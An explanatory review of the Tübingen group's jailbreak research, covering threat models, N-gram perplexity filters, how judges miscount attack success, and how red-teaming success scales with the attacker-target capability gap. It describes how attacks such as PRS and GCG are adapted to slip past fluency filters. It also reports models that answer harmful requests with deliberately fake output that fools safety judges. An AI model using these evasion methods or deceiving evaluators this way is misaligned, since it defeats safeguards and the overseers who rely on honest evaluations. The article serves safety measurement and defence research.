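# Jailbreak threat models and red-teaming scaling: the work of Jonas Geiping's group in Tübingen

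## What a jailbreak is and how its success is measured

Large language models first learn from vast amounts of text to continue or answer whatever a user types. This training does not stop them from explaining how to commit fraud, so developers add safety tuning, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a safety-tuned model answer a request it should refuse. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model to find such failures, by hand or with another model, and the large developers do it before they release a system.

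An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute with them, while one with black-box access can only send text and read the replies. An optimization-based attack searches over individual tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes) for text that jailbreaks the target, and often produces gibberish. In an LLM-based attack, a second language model writes and revises readable prompts, much as a human red-teamer would.

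Jonas Geiping leads a group in Tübingen, Germany, that has worked on both kinds of attack. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen jointly set it up in October 2023 under the name Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning. Two of its papers try to quantify jailbreaking. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) compares attacks under the same limit on how unnatural their text may be. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measures how success depends on the difference in capability between the attacking model and the attacked one. Both papers base their measurements on the number of successful attacks, as counted by a language model.

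### When an attack does harm

On his undated profile at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Geiping asks whether anyone can ever make these models "safe", how to define the word, and whether feasible technical solutions exist. On an earlier page at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, from when he was still building the group, the question is blunter: is every language model API (the interface through which outside programs reach a model) an invitation to jailbreak the model?

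Geiping's invited talk at NeurIPS 2024 was titled *When do adversarial attacks against language models matter?* In February of that year, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* that the answer depends on what the model can do besides write. If an application only returns text, the worst outcome is that a user gets information they were not supposed to have. If an assistant can read and send email, a malicious message could make it forward the whole inbox to the sender. An attack on a model that controls a robot would be worse still.

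The same paper gives reasons to doubt that developers can confine a model at all. An optimized string of 256 tokens made Llama 2, a safety-tuned model from Meta, return a preselected sequence of random numbers every time. Other strings made it reveal its hidden instructions or generate text without stopping. Geiping and colleagues also cite Wolf and colleagues (2023), who showed theoretically that, under some assumptions, a long enough prompt can force any behaviour that a model has a non-zero probability of showing.

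In the ICLR 2026 version of their paper, Panfilov and colleagues still call the real-world harm from jailbroken models "rather limited", if there is any, and expect practical risks to grow as models gain the ability to act. The two sources they cite for the claim of limited harm date from 2023 and 2024, so that claim fits the chatbots of those years better than the agents that followed.

### Threat models, in images and in text

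A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do, and which defences are in place. Without one, the claim that one attack works better than another has no clear meaning, since it may work better only because its attacker was allowed to do more.

Research on image classifiers settled this early. There the attacker takes a picture $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered picture $x'$ that it labels wrongly, under the condition

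$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le r.$$

The left side is a distance between the two pictures, often the largest change to any single pixel value. If the radius $r$ is small, a person cannot see the alteration. Every attack works within the same limit, and Boreiko and colleagues credit this shared limit with much of the progress in making classifiers robust.

Attacks on images are usually limited to changes too small to see, but there is no agreed equivalent for text. A token cannot be changed slightly, only replaced with another. A jailbreak also does not have to stay close to an original text, because the attacker is the one typing it and nobody else needs to be fooled. Attacks therefore range from meaningless strings appended to a request to imitations of human persuasion, and their inventors report different combinations of readability, number of queries, running time and length. Geiping's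 group proposes limiting N-gram perplexity, a measure of how unusual a text is.

### Requests, attempts and judges

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write it for $n$ requests with up to $K$ attempts each as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{for some } t \le K:\ J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right].$$

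Here $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the target's answer on attempt $t$, and $J$ is the judge, which returns 1 for harmful compliance and 0 otherwise. The formula counts requests rather than attempts, so one success in 25 attempts scores the same as 25 successes. Panfilov and colleagues use $K = 25$, written ASR@25.

For some time nearly every study chose its own requests and grading method. *HarmBench* (2024), by Mazeika and colleagues, gives examples: one study used 40 harmful behaviours and graded the answers by hand, another used 100 and a small trained classifier, and a third took 50 requests from an older set, AdvBench, and had GPT-4 grade the answers. AdvBench originally used substring matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases. HarmBench offered a common set of requests and a classifier to grade the answers. The requests cover subjects including cybercrime, misinformation, and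 chemical and biological harm, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). Boreiko and colleagues use 300 of the requests and leave out those about copyright, which need a different kind of grading. Panfilov and colleagues run their main comparison on the first 50.

No judge is perfect, and Boreiko and colleagues think none can be for now, because a system that recognised every jailbreak would already have solved the problem of jailbreaks. To measure how imperfect the available judges are, they compared six judge set-ups with human labels. Two authors independently labelled 2,000 answers from four models, covering all the attacks in the study on the first 50 requests. They did not know which attack or model had produced an answer, and they counted a jailbreak only if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the request.

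| Judge | Agreement with people | Failed attacks counted as jailbreaks | Jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama2-13B) | 92% | 4% | 18% |
| Llama3-70B, the group's instructions | 91% | 10% | 6% |
| Gemma2-9B, the group's instructions | 91% | 8% | 14% |
| LlamaGuard2-8B | 89% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama3-70B, JailbreakBench instructions | 84% | 3% | 42% |
| LlamaGuard-7B | 77% | 8% | 52% |

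The two Llama3-70B rows show the same model with different instructions. It missed 42% of the jailbreaks with the instructions from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, and 6% with instructions that listed the approximate categories of harm. Overall agreement reflects little of this difference. The three rates together imply that only about 30% of the labelled answers were jailbreaks, so a judge can miss many of them and still have high agreement by correctly labelling the failed attempts.

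The group chose the HarmBench classifier for its experiments because of its accuracy. Newer evidence broadly supports the choice. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six judges on 400 answers with human labels. The HarmBench classifier was right on 88.3% of them, compared with 92.3% for JADES, which splits a request into weighted sub-questions and grades each. On a second set, which was harder because it contained no refusals, the JailbreakBench judge scored 85.5%, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were jailbreaks.

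### What a judge's errors do to the score

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the arithmetic for one attempt per request. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, TPR the share of real jailbreaks that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. The expected score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

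With the HarmBench classifier's rates from the table, this comes to $0.04 + 0.78\,\alpha$. An attack that truly succeeds on 90% of requests would score about 74%, one at 50% would score 43%, and one at 5% would score about 8%. Strong attacks therefore look weaker than they are, and very weak ones look slightly stronger. The ranking of attacks stays the same as long as the error rates are the same for every attack and every target.

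A judge's error rates often differ between targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on each, the measured rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a Claude model whose way of staying safe led judges to report harm where there was none. Gibberish attacks may have a similar effect, since they can provoke confused answers that a judge counts as successes. This could bias comparisons between gibberish and readable attacks, and the table above isn't enough to rule this out because its error rates pool all attacks and all four models.

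With repeated attempts, missed jailbreaks matter less because the judge may catch a later one, but false alarms matter more because every extra answer is another chance for one. If each failed answer had an independent 4% chance of being judged a jailbreak, 25 failures in a row would produce at least one false success 64% of the time. The real figure is probably far lower, because judges rarely mistake a flat refusal for a jailbreak and their errors on the same request tend to be correlated. Still, ASR@25 tends to overstate success, while a single-attempt score from the same judge would mostly understate it.

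### Answers that only sound harmful

Later work from the group undermines the assumption behind all of this, that a careful enough judge can tell a harmful answer from a harmless one by reading it. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, by Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), reports that some leading models respond to harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is deliberately wrong or useless in practice. These answers fooled every judge tested that relied on the text alone.

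According to Papernotes, a site of machine-written paper summaries, the researchers told more than 80 models that they had to give up honesty, helpfulness or harmlessness, showed them an example of each choice and let them decide. Many chose to give up honesty. Results varied even among models from the same developer, with Grok-3 rarely faking an answer and Grok-4 often doing so. More capable models were not reliably more willing to fake (the correlation was 0.21 over 41 models, not statistically significant), but the judges found their fakes more convincing.

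A linear probe did work. This simple classifier reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. On three open models, it flagged at least 99.6% of the fakes and raised false alarms on 0.5% to 4.8% of ordinary answers. The method needs access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for closed models.

The researchers tested the judges on fakes that they had instructed the models to produce. The result therefore shows that judges can be fooled, but not how often this happens in an ordinary jailbreak experiment. Each accepted fake raises the measured ASR, and the most capable targets produce the fakes that are hardest to spot, so those targets may look easier to break than they are.

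### Comparing scores between studies

A perfect judge would not be enough to make two published success rates comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which a new method that varied text-generation settings scored 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, a well-known optimization-based attack. The new method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while GCG had one. If a request succeeds in 1% of tries, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 392 tries is $1 - 0.99^{392}$, or about 98%.

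Chouldechova and colleagues then tested repetition alone by sending each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods, the best had reached 88% on that model and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies' judges differed, so the five-point gap between repetition and the best method means little. The requests were also doubtful, since Chouldechova and colleagues found only one of ten in the political activities category whose answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy.

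Experiments published by Nguyen and colleagues in October 2026 show the same problem within a single study. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests. Translating the request into a language with little training data succeeded in 96.0% of cases by substring matching, but in only 2.7% according to a model that graded how specific and convincing the answer was. They reviewed 50 answers from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which suggests that substring matching counted many failures as successes. The number of attempts mattered as much as the choice of judge. On Vicuna, the success rate of an attack that rewrites the request was 32 percentage points higher than that of an attack that wraps it in a fictional story. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers across five lines of search, while the story attack got one answer.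 When the rewriting attack was limited to five answers in one line of search and the story attack also got five, the rewriting attack's success rate was 50 points lower.

Each of the two Tübingen papers uses a fixed set of requests and a fixed judge, which removes the crudest of these problems, but the scores in one paper can't be compared directly with those in the other. Boreiko and colleagues judge the model's answer to an attack's finished jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues count a request as broken if any of up to 25 attempts works, and then take the best result among four attacks, so a higher score in their paper does not show that models had become easier to break.

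## Comparing attacks under one limit on unnatural text

Natural text consists mostly of familiar word combinations, unlike the gibberish that many optimization-based attacks produce. In *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko and colleagues use this difference to set a single limit for all attacks on text, of the kind image research already had. The limit excludes any text in which too many neighbouring tokens hardly ever occur together. They first published the proposal in October 2024 and revised it for the machine learning conference ICML in 2025.

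### An earlier filter

The idea began as a defence. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, a study that Geiping co-authored at the University of Maryland, tried to catch attack strings by their perplexity. For a text of $n$ tokens, a language model's perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

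where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick from 100 equally likely tokens.

Jain and colleagues tried to stop GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), an attack that appends a string of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the target's gradients, which show how a change in the input would change the output, to choose replacement tokens that make a refusal less likely. With no defence in place, GCG succeeded on 79% of requests against the open model Vicuna, but almost none of its strings got past the filter. They then built an adaptive attack, one redesigned with knowledge of the defence it has to pass. They made GCG favour low perplexity as well as compliance, and found that it could rarely achieve both. With a mild preference for fluency, most strings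 passed a filter that averaged over the whole prompt, but only 20% passed one that checked every stretch of ten tokens. A stronger preference made the attack less effective than sending the request alone.

The ten-token version of the filter wrongly flagged about 9% of harmless instructions. The rate ranged from about 2% when ChatGLM computed the perplexity to 16% when Guanaco did.

Another attack from the same year, described in *AutoDAN* (2023), fared better against such filters. This gradient-based method produced strings with a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. To push the attack's success rate below 60%, a filter would have had to flag more than 90% of normal prompts. Boreiko and colleagues credit only the Maryland study, not *AutoDAN*, with adapting attacks to a perplexity filter.

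### How N-gram perplexity works

Boreiko and colleagues replace the language model with a table of counts. An N-gram is a sequence of $N$ tokens, and they use pairs, or bigrams. They counted every bigram in one trillion tokens of Dolma, an open collection of web pages, books, code, Reddit posts and scientific papers. If $C(u)$ is the number of times that token $u$ appears and $C(uv)$ the number of times that $v$ directly follows it, the probability of $v$ after $u$ is

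$$P(v \mid u) = \frac{C(uv)+1}{C(u)+V},$$

where $V$ is the number of different tokens in the vocabulary. Adding 1 to every count (Laplace smoothing) keeps a pair that never occurs in the corpus from having a probability of zero, which would make the perplexity infinite. If $u$ appears a billion times and $v$ never follows it, the probability comes to about one in a billion.

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the text. Each window contains seven bigrams, and its perplexity is the geometric mean of their inverse probabilities:

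$$\mathrm{PPL}_2 = \left(\prod_{i=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/7}.$$

A text fails if any window scores above 38,276, a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes. Checking each window separately can catch a short burst of gibberish that an average over a long prompt could hide.

Suppose six of the seven bigrams in a window each have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the seventh has a probability of 1 in a billion. The product of the inverse probabilities is $10^{18} \times 10^{9} = 10^{27}$, and its seventh root, the perplexity, is about 7,200, so the window passes. If two of the seven bigrams are that rare, the product is $10^{33}$ and the perplexity is about 51,800, so the window fails.

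The threshold therefore limits the product for a window to about $10^{32}$. A single pairing can't exceed that limit if the other six are as ordinary as in the example. No token appears more than a trillion times in a corpus of a trillion tokens, so even a pair that never occurs has a probability of at least roughly one in a trillion, and the perplexity stays below about 19,300. An attacker can thus include one very strange pairing in a window, or several milder ones.

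Longer N-grams would capture more context, but a corpus would contain too few examples of each. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, allows about a billion different pairs, so each pair appears about a thousand times on average in a trillion-token corpus. The same vocabulary allows about 33 trillion triples, far more than the corpus has tokens, so many harmless triples would have a count of zero, just like gibberish.

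A language model's own perplexity takes in much more context than a table of pairs, but its value depends on the model that computes it, as the range of false alarms in the Maryland study illustrates. Boreiko and colleagues reject it as a common measure for that reason. A table of counts gives a text the same score whichever model is under attack. It also needs no neural network, and anyone can look up which pair caused a rejection.

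The threat model also gives the attacker only a single turn, so the attacker can't wear the target down over a conversation. The target has a safe system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to behave safely. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the elementary arithmetic steps that a computer performs. The 2024 version limited FLOPs as well as perplexity. The ICML abstract describes only the check on the text, although the paper still reports how many FLOPs each attack uses.

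### Five attacks before and after adaptation

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten models, using the 300 HarmBench requests. Besides GCG, they tested PRS, which starts from a ready-made template and makes random token changes, keeping those that bring the target closer to complying. AutoDAN (not the attack of the same name above) uses a genetic algorithm to produce variants of handwritten jailbreaks. BEAST builds its string one token at a time from candidates to which the target assigns high probability. PAIR, the only LLM-based attack, rewrites the request after each refusal.

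Without the filter, PRS was by far the strongest attack, with an average ASR of 89% over the ten models. With the filter, its ASR fell to zero. The researchers then adapted PRS to use only text that passes the filter, and its ASR rose to 82%. GCG's ASR fell from 28% to about 1% with the filter and rose to 24% after adaptation. PAIR, which already writes fluent text, stayed at 13%.

If tested only against the original attacks, the filter would have appeared to stop PRS completely. The same mistake has occurred with more elaborate defences. Nasr and colleagues (2025), cited in *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), used adaptive attacks to break 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original reports had put the attackers' success near zero.

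The result also answers a question from Jain and colleagues, who suspected that perplexity filters withstood attacks because methods for searching over text were still weak, and asked whether better ones would come. PRS is much better than those methods, but the filter here uses a bigram table, which makes it easier to pass than a filter using a language model that reads the whole context.

Attacks that search over tokens therefore did much better than the LLM-based attack, PAIR, even under a limit that penalizes only unnatural text. The filter did not lower PAIR's success rate, yet PAIR still trailed adapted PRS by 69 percentage points, more than the judge's known error rates can explain. GCG's lead over PAIR was much smaller, at 11 points. Most of the evidence that optimization works better comes from adapted PRS, which starts from a handwritten template.

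### How natural the surviving text is

Adapted PRS text only just satisfies the limit, with a median N-gram perplexity of 36,045, about 6% below the threshold. The text was still gibberish when measured with Llama 2. Its perplexity was 56,338, far above the limit of 5,000 that Boreiko and colleagues set when they used Llama 2 perplexity as a filter. The N-gram filter scores only pairs of adjacent tokens, so it can't detect text that makes no sense as a whole if every pair is plausible.

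A language model's perplexity might therefore have been the harder limit to meet. Boreiko and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 50 requests. PRS reached a 62% success rate whether they adapted it to the N-gram filter or to the model's own perplexity, but adapting it to perplexity took more than four times as much computation. This favours the perplexity filter for a developer who wants attacks to require more computation, and the N-gram filter for a researcher who wants to compare many attacks. Both conclusions are tentative because the test covered only one small model and few requests.

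The threshold matters more than the type of perplexity did in that test. When the researchers tightened the N-gram threshold, the ASR of adapted PRS dropped from 82% to about 25%. They had chosen the looser threshold so that almost no natural text would fail. A stricter one would weaken the attack but also block more legitimate users.

Because the filter is a list of counts, the researchers could also look up each bigram in a successful attack and see which part of Dolma it came from. Boreiko and colleagues found that effective attacks rely on infrequent bigrams. Some never occur in the corpus, while others are rare in general but typical of a particular source, such as Reddit or computer code. Safety tuning may cover these kinds of text less well than ordinary prose, in which case a model's weak points would partly depend on the composition of its training data.

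The counts alone don't show that rarity itself weakens a model's refusals. Most of the billion possible pairs are rare, so any search that tries tokens at random will produce many rare pairs whether or not they help. Showing that rarity matters would require replacing the rare pairs in a working attack with common ones, keeping the rest of the attack fixed, and measuring how much the success rate drops.

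### Whether fluency is the right limit

The Maryland study contains an objection to the whole approach. Jain and colleagues saw "little value in making attacks invisible" because there was no human reader to fool. They proposed limiting the attacker's computation instead, since GCG needed five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers. The FLOP budget in the 2024 version of the threat model follows that proposal.

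A common limit can still be useful for comparison even if no attacker has to respect it, and this one corresponds to a defence that any provider could run with almost no extra computation. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes the N-gram model as a guardrail and proposes an even simpler filter, which counts characters per token. Tokenizers store common strings as single tokens, so an enciphered message splits into many short tokens, which lowers the count.

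A more serious problem is that measuring fluency misses a large class of attacks. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defences that inspect the user's input, ran a perplexity detector over 3,000 records of attacks written in fluent language. The detector never fired at any of the five thresholds tested, although 346 of the attacks succeeded. The same reasoning applies to the N-gram filter, though it is a different detector. An elaborate fictional scenario may be a very unusual message to send to a chatbot even though each pair of words in it is common. The Tübingen threat model counts such a text as natural, and its limit does not account for the effort that went into writing it.

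The limit also often rejects ordinary text in other languages, because its counts come from Dolma, an English-language corpus. Boreiko and colleagues found that the filter rejects 29% of requests in German and 69% in Finnish, so no provider with international users could deploy it in that form. It would also distort comparisons, because an attack that translates a request into Finnish would usually fail the check even if the text seemed natural to a Finnish speaker. Counts from a multilingual corpus might reduce the problem, but they would also give an attacker who mixes languages more token pairs to use.

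### Counting computation instead

Two studies from 2026 instead compare attacks by the compute they use, and they reach a different result. In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026) followed four types of attack as their compute budgets grew. They fitted each type with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Prompting-based attacks tended to achieve more per FLOP than optimization-based ones. They also combined high success with high stealth, meaning that their text was inconspicuous.

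Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG and PAIR with JailBroken, an attack that picks from eight ready-made disguises for a request. They measured how much computation each attack needed to succeed on half of the HarmBench requests. The table gives their averages in trillions of FLOPs for three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, where B stands for billions of parameters.

| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
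| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| JailBroken (templates) | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 |

On the 7B model, GCG needed about ten times as much computation as PAIR. It also succeeded less often within the study's ten-step limit, at 73% compared with 97% for PAIR. GCG had done better than PAIR in the Tübingen experiment, so the two studies' results don't differ only because one adjusts for computation.

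Several differences between the set-ups could explain the reversal. Ten steps are very few for GCG, which the Maryland study ran for 500. The targets also differed, and safety training can considerably change the gap between attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, PAIR succeeded on 98% of requests and GCG on 36%, but against a version with extra safety training on readable attacks, PAIR succeeded on 75% and GCG on 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues also used neither a fluency filter nor PRS, the attack responsible for most of optimization's lead in the Tübingen study. Their figures show that GCG needs a lot of compute to break a model, which is compatible with a more effective token search winning when compute is unlimited.

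At each step GCG runs 128 candidate strings through the target, so the compute it needs rises with the target's size even if the larger model is no harder to break. From 0.5B to 7B, the model grows about 15-fold and the compute needed to succeed on half the requests grows 20-fold, so most of the increase comes from running a bigger model. PAIR sends the target one prompt per step, and much of its compute goes to an attacker and a judge whose sizes stay the same.

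FLOPs also don't measure all of an attacker's effort. A template takes no computation once it exists, however many hours people spent finding one that works. Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their figures leave out this labour. The omission makes PRS look more efficient than it is in their experiment, and it helps make the template attack look the least demanding in the table above. A fair comparison would have to put human labour and computation on one scale, perhaps money, and then decide how to divide the cost of a template among everyone who reuses it.

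The age of the Tübingen targets is another reason for caution. The ten models were small even by the standards of 2024, and an attacker could run them and search against them directly. To attack a closed model with GCG, an attacker has to find a string on an open model and hope it also works on the closed one. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved strings from Qwen2.5 0.5B to Qwen3-8B, 15% of requests succeeded, and more computation did not raise the figure much. PAIR needs only the target's replies, and its 13% success rate in the Tübingen tests depends partly on the model that wrote the prompts, which researchers can replace with a stronger one.

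## How attack success depends on the capability gap

Panfilov and colleagues measured how much the choice of attacking model matters by having language models of very different ability attack one another. The first version of their paper, *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, appeared in May 2025 and covered two attacks and more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The ICLR version of February 2026 covered four attacks and about 600 pairs, with "laws" in the title changed to "trends". "Trends" is more accurate, because the relationship they found between the capability gap and attack success is strong for some targets and weak for others.

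### Attackers, targets and methods

The attackers were 22 open models from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Safety-tuned models usually refuse to help with red-teaming, so the researchers fine-tuned each attacker to stop refusing. This lowered most of its benchmark scores only slightly. The 29 targets kept their safety tuning and included the original versions of the attackers as well as closed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Every target had a system prompt with the same instruction to behave safely.

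Each attacker worked on the first 50 HarmBench requests, with up to 25 attempts per request. The researchers used four methods:

- PAIR rewrites the request after each attempt, using the target's reply and a judge's feedback.
- TAP works like PAIR but branches into several rewrites at once and drops the least promising.
- PAP rephrases the request with persuasion techniques that people use on each other.
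- Crescendo holds a conversation that starts harmlessly and moves towards the request step by step.

For each pair, the researchers kept the success rate of the best method. In the first version, PAIR did best in 490 pairs and Crescendo in 83, though they ran Crescendo on only some pairs. Crescendo tended to outperform PAIR against the better protected targets.

### The gap and the fitted curve

Panfilov and colleagues measure general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Simply subtracting one score from another would treat a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 like a rise from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second cuts the error rate from 11% to 1%. They therefore convert each score $p$ to its logit, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

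$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On this scale the first rise is 0.54 and the second 2.50. If $s_a$ and $s_t$ are the scores of attacker and target, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \mathrm{logit}(s_a) - \mathrm{logit}(s_t),$$

which is positive when the attacker is the more capable of the two. For each target, the researchers fit a straight line to the results of all its attackers:

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = k\,\delta + b.$$

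The line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when converted back to percentages. The slope $k$ determines how quickly success rises with the gap, and $b$ determines the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable.

Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scores 0.41 and has $k = 1.45$ and $b = -0.43$. An attacker scoring 0.62, about the level of the strongest in the study, has a gap of $0.49 - (-0.36) = 0.85$. The line gives $1.45 \times 0.85 - 0.43 = 0.80$, which corresponds to a predicted success rate of 69%. For an attacker scoring 0.21, the gap is $-0.96$ and the predicted rate is 14%.

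The table shows this fit and seven others. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in success rates that the curve accounts for.

| Target | $k$ | $b$ | Predicted ASR at zero gap | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.18 | −4.15 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.23 | −1.78 | 14% | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.45 | −0.43 | 39% | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.65 | 1.52 | 82% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.06 | 1.31 | 79% | 0.62 |
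| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.30 | 2.98 | 95% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.18 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.31 |
| o3 | 1.01 | 0.73 | 67% | 0.29 |

The caption of the fit table in the ICLR version still refers to "both attacks", and the table's numbers are identical to those in the first version. The published fits therefore seem to use only PAIR and Crescendo, and they cover 27 of the 29 targets.

Within one target's fit, the target's own score is a constant, so subtracting it shifts the curve sideways and changes $b$ without affecting the curve's shape or $R^2$. The individual fits therefore show how success depends on the attacker. Testing whether it depends on the gap requires comparing targets. If only the gap mattered, $k$ and $b$ would be the same for every target, but an attacker as capable as its target would succeed on 2% of requests against Llama 2 7B and on 95% against Qwen2.5 32B.

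The researchers also tried other definitions of the gap. On average, the logit version accounted for 60% of the variation, the plain difference between scores for 57%, and the logarithm of their ratio for 62%. They kept the logit because they expect it to do better as models approach perfect scores. This is reasonable, but their data include few models in that range and do not yet support it.

### What makes an attacker effective

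Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rate rises almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The ICLR version gives the correlation as above 0.88 in its introduction and as 0.84 in a later section. The first version gives 0.84 in both places, so the lower figure may be left over from that version. The trend also holds on ClearHarm, a separate set of requests meant to be unambiguously harmful.

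Part of the rise may come from attackers getting better at following a format rather than at jailbreaking. PAIR and Crescendo require the attacker to write its messages in a fixed format, and the researchers count a malformed message as a failed attempt because they attribute such failures to the attacker's own incapability. But a small model that can't keep to the format would look like a poor persuader even if its arguments were good.

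Panfilov and colleagues also compared attack success with scores on different parts of MMLU-Pro. Attack success correlated most strongly with the social-science scores and less strongly with the science and engineering scores. They infer that effective attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasion, and they want developers to measure those abilities before release. The correlations are weak evidence for this recommendation, though it may be sound. More capable models score higher on nearly every test, as the researchers point out, so every correlation is high and the ranking depends on small differences among 22 models. A better test would be to make one model more persuasive while keeping its other abilities fixed.

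In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) found flattery or rapport-building in 85% of the attacking models' messages and an educational or research pretext in 69%. But the models' instructions had already listed most of the strategies they used, and the models added few of their own. The counts therefore show that models can use persuasion when instructed to, but not whether models that are better at persuasion are also better at jailbreaking.

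The judge in the attack loop mattered less than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and varied the judge that gave them feedback. A more capable judge raised ASR@1, here the success rate of the single prompt the judge ranks highest, but left ASR@25 almost unchanged. Better judges were better at selecting from the prompts the attacker had written, but their feedback did not lead it to write better ones.

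These results help explain why PAIR looked so weak in the group's perplexity study, where it averaged 13%. In the worked example above, changing only the attacker raises the predicted success rate on one target from 14% to 69%. The two studies also use different targets and score attacks differently, and neither paper separates the effects of attacker, target and scoring.

### Whether capable targets are harder to break

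For each target, Panfilov and colleagues took the highest success rate any attacker reached. This rate declines gradually as targets become more capable, then drops steeply once a target outscores the strongest attacker. A sigmoid curve explains 83% of the variation. According to Panfilov and colleagues, Ren and colleagues (2024) had already found that human-like jailbreaks succeed less often on more capable models, but had not described the shape of the decline.

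The 83% leaves out four of the 29 targets, all early Llama models (Llama 3 8B and the three sizes of Llama 2). These models score low on MMLU-Pro but are very hard to break. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that MMLU-Pro is a poor measure of these models' defences, and that heavy safety tuning can protect a system even against much stronger attackers. Both conclusions seem right, but they also mean that the curve describes how developers have usually tuned their models, and that developers could break the pattern by tuning future ones differently.

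Another weakness is that the steep drop in attack success could reflect developers' safety work as much as capability. The open targets also served as attackers, so only closed models could be far more capable than the strongest attacker. The first version included five closed models, all from Google and OpenAI, which may have put more work into safety than the makers of the open models.

Comparing two sizes from the same family removes some of this difference, and the trend in the published fits then reverses. An equally capable attacker succeeds on 39% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B and on 82% against Llama 3.1 70B. An attacker that matches the 70B model is stronger than one that matches the 8B model, but this does not fully explain the gap. The best attacker in the study was about as capable as the 70B model or more so, and its predicted success is roughly 80% or higher against that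 model, compared with 69% against the 8B model. One possible reason is that small models sometimes comply but write an answer too poor to count as harmful. Panfilov and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025) for a similar effect.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that size without safety training is not a reliable defence. The study tested models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters against GCG and two other attacks that append tokens. When the task was classifying film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. When the task was detecting spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another about a fiftieth of its size. Most of the models had no safety training and the tasks were mainly classification, so the results bear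 only indirectly on chatbots.

The fits are also weak for the targets that matter most for the future, accounting for only 29% of the variation for o3 and 31% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the remaining variation is noise. With 50 requests, a true success rate of 20% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, which is large when every attacker does poorly. The researchers' best evidence for the frontier is that the curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely predicted the results for the closed reasoning models, which they had held out as a test. But they picked Qwen2.5 from several families because its curve matched best. The Llama 3 curve would have predicted fewer successful attacks.

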